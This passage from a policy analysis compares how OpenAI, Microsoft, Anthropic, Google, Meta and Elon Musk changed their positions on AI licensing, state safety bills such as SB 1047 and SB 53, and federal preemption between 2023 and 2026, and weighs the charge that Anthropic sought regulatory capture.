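On 25 May 2023, nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call for licensing and for a new regulator to run it. Smith's plan for regulating AI, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), also proposed a second licence, for operators of data centres where companies test or run highly capable models. OpenAI made a similar suggestion to the NTIA 18 days later.

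Smith gave more detail than Altman had. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. A data-centre operator would need adequate cyber and physical security, and might have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. Smith wanted to start with a compute threshold and soon replace it with a capability threshold.

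Microsoft had an obvious interest in this design because it ran some of the world's largest data centres, including one in Iowa with a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI alone. Smith seems to have anticipated the objection, writing that model developers could also qualify to run their own licensed infrastructure. But he offered Microsoft's help in defining the threshold and conditions for a licence, which would have given a future licensee a role in writing its own rules.

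In May 2023 Smith predicted that licensing "will only become more important" as models improved. That September he told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that their framework, which put licensing first, embraced many of Microsoft's principles (Smith (2023)). His prepared statement for the Senate Commerce Committee hearing of 8 May 2025 dealt with electricity, research, skills and exports, and did not mention licensing. When Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what the industry needed from government, Smith began his answer with "More electricians."

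The official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, also contains Smith's reply to Cruz's question about a heavy-handed approval process. Smith agreed with Altman, who had just called such a process disastrous, and said the country had to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements including at state levels". When Lummis asked whether anyone disputed Altman's criticism of a patchwork of state laws, neither Smith nor any other witness did.

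Smith was more open to a government role than Altman was, for example in backing NIST standards. He told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that the United States could not influence other countries' rules if it had none of its own. His example was privacy, where Congress never passed a national law and most large American companies now follow European rules at home.

Microsoft therefore moved in the same direction as OpenAI over the same two years, and by May 2025 Smith and Altman were agreeing with each other under Cruz's questioning. This shared shift may reflect the companies' partnership as much as the political climate. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Smith told the senators that Microsoft's Copilot products started from OpenAI's models. The companies were probably also discussing their positions with each other, since Smith had written in 2023 that OpenAI had "important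 forthcoming contributions" on licensing.

### Anthropic's tests and its letters on SB 1047

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding its competitor Anthropic, testified on 25 July 2023 to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he proposed that new models should have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. He did not use the word "licence", but his proposal would require somebody to keep models that failed the tests off the market.

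Amodei suggested that NIST oversee the tests, which would not require a new agency. He did not mention revoking permission or propose lighter rules for small developers. He warned more frankly than Altman that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome". To address the worry about China, he proposed tightening control of chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting model weights from theft. He argued that these measures would give the United States enough of a lead to be strict with its own companies.

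He based the urgency on six months of work with biosecurity specialists. They had found that 2023 models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought models might be able to supply all of them within two or three years.

A year later, on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill SB 1047 as it stood. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over inadequate precautions when no harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted every developer spending more than $100 million on a model to publish a safety plan, with each company deciding what went into its own. Under its proposal, the state could act against a company that lied about its plan or failed to carry it out. If a catastrophe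 happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company was liable.

Anthropic defended this liability in the letter by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Nobody blames the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the company had no way of preventing it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to the public to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

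This was a retreat from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he called for compulsory tests that a model must pass before release, the strictest kind of pre-harm enforcement. By July 2024, Anthropic was arguing that the state should not even prescribe the contents of a safety plan. It explained that the science was too young and that regulators might pick the wrong measures, but Amodei had already told the senators that AI testing was in its infancy when he asked for the tests. Anthropic did have one new piece of evidence, which was that it had since written its own safety policy and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It also doubted that a new state agency would understand frontier models, an objection that would not apply in the same way to NIST.

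Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic listed the changes it wanted and promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of them. Wiener said his August amendments took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, as Anthropic had asked, but did not meet its requests for a longer deadline for reporting incidents and an end to the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers.

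On 21 August, the day Kwon sent OpenAI's objections to Wiener, Amodei wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) now thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and it expected companies like itself to manage the burden. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that badly written audit rules would distract from safety. Amodei leaned towards the bill but did not endorse it or ask Newsom to sign it.

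In the letters of 21 August, Amodei agreed with Kwon that, in theory, the federal government might be the best place to deal with threats to national security. Kwon asked California to leave the matter to Washington. Amodei feared that Congress would not act in time, and pointed out that California could draw on the expertise of the federal AI Safety Institute through its published guidance. As Amodei feared, Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law more than two years later.

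### Anthropic on state and federal law since 2025

Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, to which OpenAI responded politely. In a *New York Times* essay of June 2025, Amodei argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and that a ban without a federal standard would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. He asked for a national transparency law and accepted that it could displace state laws. He too was asking for much less than in 2023, when he wanted models to be required to pass tests.

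That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The company contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was a harsher judgment of SB 1047 than Amodei had given Newsom. SB 53's flexible safety frameworks, 15-day reporting deadline and late exclusion of contractors from the whistleblower protections all matched requests Anthropic had made in July 2024.

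The endorsement was therefore no great sacrifice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of laws up to June 2026, found that the more modest state bills, which mirrored what the industry already did, had become law, while the strictest had failed. A company that supports one of the modest bills mostly agrees to continue its existing practices, though a court can now enforce them.

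On 10 June 2026, Anthropic called for rules that went "beyond transparency" (Quartz, 2026). Its proposed framework would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of these worse (Anthropic, 2026). It would also require them to publish a risk report at least every six months, which an independent evaluator would review before saying publicly whether it agreed. Civil penalties would rise with a company's global revenue.

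The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train their models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that spent $300 million training a single model might therefore be exempt, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic conceded that a capability threshold might become necessary as training gets cheaper.

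Its most important proposal would let the government "block or deter" dangerous releases. An agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked proper access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

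Under the licence Altman proposed in 2023, a developer could not release a model until an agency agreed, whereas under Anthropic's framework it could release the model unless the agency showed that something specific had gone wrong. Anthropic also offered several options for the blocking power and said that legislators could start with something lighter. Under one option the agency would have to persuade a court, and under another it could not rely on its own view of the risk. Even so, the framework goes further than OpenAI's June blueprint, which ruled out a veto. Amodei published an accompanying essay that took aviation regulation as its model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. He had also compared AI models to aeroplanes in his 2023 testimony.

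The two companies also set different conditions for preemption. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. The framework requires that law to be at least as strong as the measures the framework proposes. Even then, the federal law would displace state law only on functions Congress had expressly taken over, an approach the company called "surgical" preemption, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Great American AI Act, which made federal testing voluntary, would not have met the framework's standard.

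### Google, Meta and Elon Musk

Google never asked for licences. In a May 2023 white paper, which Smith quoted with approval, it recommended that governments direct "sectoral regulators" to apply their existing powers to AI, much as IBM had told the Senate. The next month it told the NTIA that it preferred regulation by existing agencies, advised by NIST, to a new AI department. In 2024 it sent Wiener a letter of concern about SB 1047, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, it asked the White House to support a federal law that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI.

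Meta was hostile to licensing from the start, judging by the accusations of regulatory capture that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, made in 2023. It told Wiener in a letter that SB 1047 threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. In 2025 the moratorium on state laws was one of its main aims in Washington. These positions suited Meta's practice of giving its models away.

Elon Musk wanted a regulator but did not commit to licences. After a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023, he told reporters that the industry needed a referee. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, calling it a tough call, and said that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The bill would have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, and probably his own company, xAI, so his motives for supporting it are hard to interpret. His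 post did not address preemption.

### Which positions moved together

The table sets these positions beside OpenAI's. A dash means that the documents described above do not address the subject.

| | Licensing | State safety laws | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: for. 2025: against prior approval. 2026: compulsory evaluation without a veto | 2024: against SB 1047. 2025: asked to satisfy California through other agreements. 2026: for Illinois's SB 315 | 2025: for, with voluntary federal cooperation. 2026: for, once federal rules are in place |
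| Microsoft | 2023: for, covering models and data centres. 2025: against preapproval | 2025: against state preapproval | 2025: for the moratorium |
| Anthropic | 2023: tests that models must pass. 2025: transparency only. 2026: a power to block releases | July 2024: against SB 1047 as written. August 2024: leaning for it. 2025: for SB 53 | 2025: against the moratorium. 2026: only after an equally strong federal law |
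| Google | 2023: preferred existing regulators | 2024: concerned about SB 1047 | 2025: for |
| Meta | 2023: its chief AI scientist against | 2024: critical of SB 1047 | 2025: for the moratorium |
| Elon Musk | 2023: wanted a regulator | 2024: for SB 1047 | – |

The licensing column best supports the political climate as an explanation for these changes. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all wanted some kind of official check in 2023, but none of them was asking for one in the spring and summer of 2025, when the administration and the Senate's Republican leaders opposed it. Demands rose again in 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual skill at hacking. Administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks then began to take them seriously. OpenAI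 and Anthropic both published stronger proposals in June.

One model changed both the political climate and the evidence, so it is hard to tell which of them moved executives' positions. Anthropic can more easily claim to have followed the evidence, because it had said in advance what it would do. Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two to three years, once the industry knew more about what worked. Anthropic asked for such rules 22 months later.

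OpenAI and Anthropic differed much more clearly on state laws and preemption. In August 2024 President Biden's reporting requirement was still in force, and his administration was not pressing companies to oppose regulation. Both companies were San Francisco laboratories selling general-purpose models, and SB 1047 would have put the same duties on them. They gave California different advice on the same amended text in the same week. They disagreed again in 2025 over the moratorium, when the political pressure to support it was strong. The political climate may explain why OpenAI stopped talking about licences in front of Cruz, but it cannot explain the company's letter to Wiener or its request for preemption.

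The comparison is a limited test because it covers only six cases and the companies' interests were similar but not identical. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious laboratory, so it loses less than its rivals when a law makes everyone publish a safety plan. In its first letter on SB 1047, Anthropic described itself as a pioneer of such plans, and in its second it complained that some competitors still had none. The documents also record what each company told officials in writing, which may differ from what its lobbyists said in private.

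### The capture charge against Anthropic

In a public statement in October 2025, Amodei answered David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. He said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that it had supported SB 53's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but a weaker one when it comes to larger rivals. The 2026 framework covers any company that trains large models and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would immediately cover a well-funded newcomer with no revenue. Anthropic already had much of the machinery needed to comply, while a competitor with looser practices would have to build it, so the framework would raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

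But Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 fits the accusation of regulatory capture poorly. It asked California to remove the regulator from the bill, although a company hoping to capture a regulator would want one with some power. It also proposed letting officials raise the threshold for covered models, which would exempt more developers, but did not ask that they be able to lower it. In 2026 it suggested that the government might assign evaluators to companies at random to stop them from shopping for lenient ones, which would remove one of the easier ways for a large developer to bend the system in its favour.
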